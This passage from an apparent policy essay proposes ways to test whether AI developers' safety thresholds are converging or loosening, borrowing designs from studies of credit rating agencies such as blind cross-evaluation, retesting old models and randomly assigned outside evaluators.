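| 1.5 times as high | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 2 times as high | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 4 times as high | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 12 times as high | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

All three companies might say that a model must "significantly help" a novice, yet the table would show that Cedar tolerates much more help than Alder, perhaps because it uses a different baseline. If the evaluators repeated the exercise whenever a company revised its framework, they could see whether the thresholds were becoming more alike or only their wording was.

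The evaluators shouldn't know which company wrote which threshold, and several teams should judge each threshold independently. If the teams disagree about whether a model has crossed Birch's threshold, that is also useful to know, because it means the wording is too vague. For a threshold that depends on expected harm, as Google DeepMind's does, all the teams would need to use the same estimate of the number of attackers.

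The same exercise would allow a version of the CDO study, which compared the rating an agency gave with the rating its own model implied. The AI version would compare a company's decision about its model with the decision outsiders reach by applying the company's own rules. Suppose outsiders conclude that one of Birch's models has crossed Birch's threshold, but Birch has declared it safe. One such gap could be an honest difference of judgement. But if the gaps appear mainly where Cedar's looser threshold would let the same model through, Birch is probably adjusting towards Cedar.

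This would show that Birch adjusted, but not whether it was copying Cedar's judgement or trying to keep its customers. The researchers would need other evidence to tell which.

Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular already have some of the necessary expertise, but deciding who should pay them is a harder problem. If each developer chooses and pays its own evaluators, the evaluators will be in the same position as the rating agencies, and a developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can hire another. Griffin and colleagues recommend that rating agencies publish their assumptions, their fees and every departure from their models. Evaluators of AI could do the same, and a regulator or a shared fund could assign them to developers.

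### Other designs that carry over

Retesting old models would partly make up for the lack of defaults. Much of the evidence against the CDO ratings came from the agencies' own later downgrades, made when nobody was trying to sell the securities any more. Evaluators could similarly take a model that a developer declared safe two years ago and test it with today's better methods. If they mostly find that models were more dangerous than their developers said, and rarely less dangerous, the original judgements were biased. Retesting would show only whether the developer applied a threshold honestly and competently, not whether the threshold was in the right place.

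Comparing a developer's reactions to different rivals could also help test whether shared news explains them. If OpenAI tightened its safeguards after announcements by Anthropic but not after equally informative ones by xAI, shared news would be a poor explanation. With so few announcements, such a pattern would be suggestive at best.

The analyst-rotation study has the most convincing of these designs, but it is probably also the hardest to transfer to AI developers. Only a few people at each developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and those who leave often join a rival, taking evidence and opinions with them. Rotating outside evaluators would work better. If a regulator assigned them at random, some developers would get a strict team by chance, and researchers could check whether rivals became stricter too. The strict team would have to publish only its verdict, because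 any new evidence would give rivals an independent reason to change.
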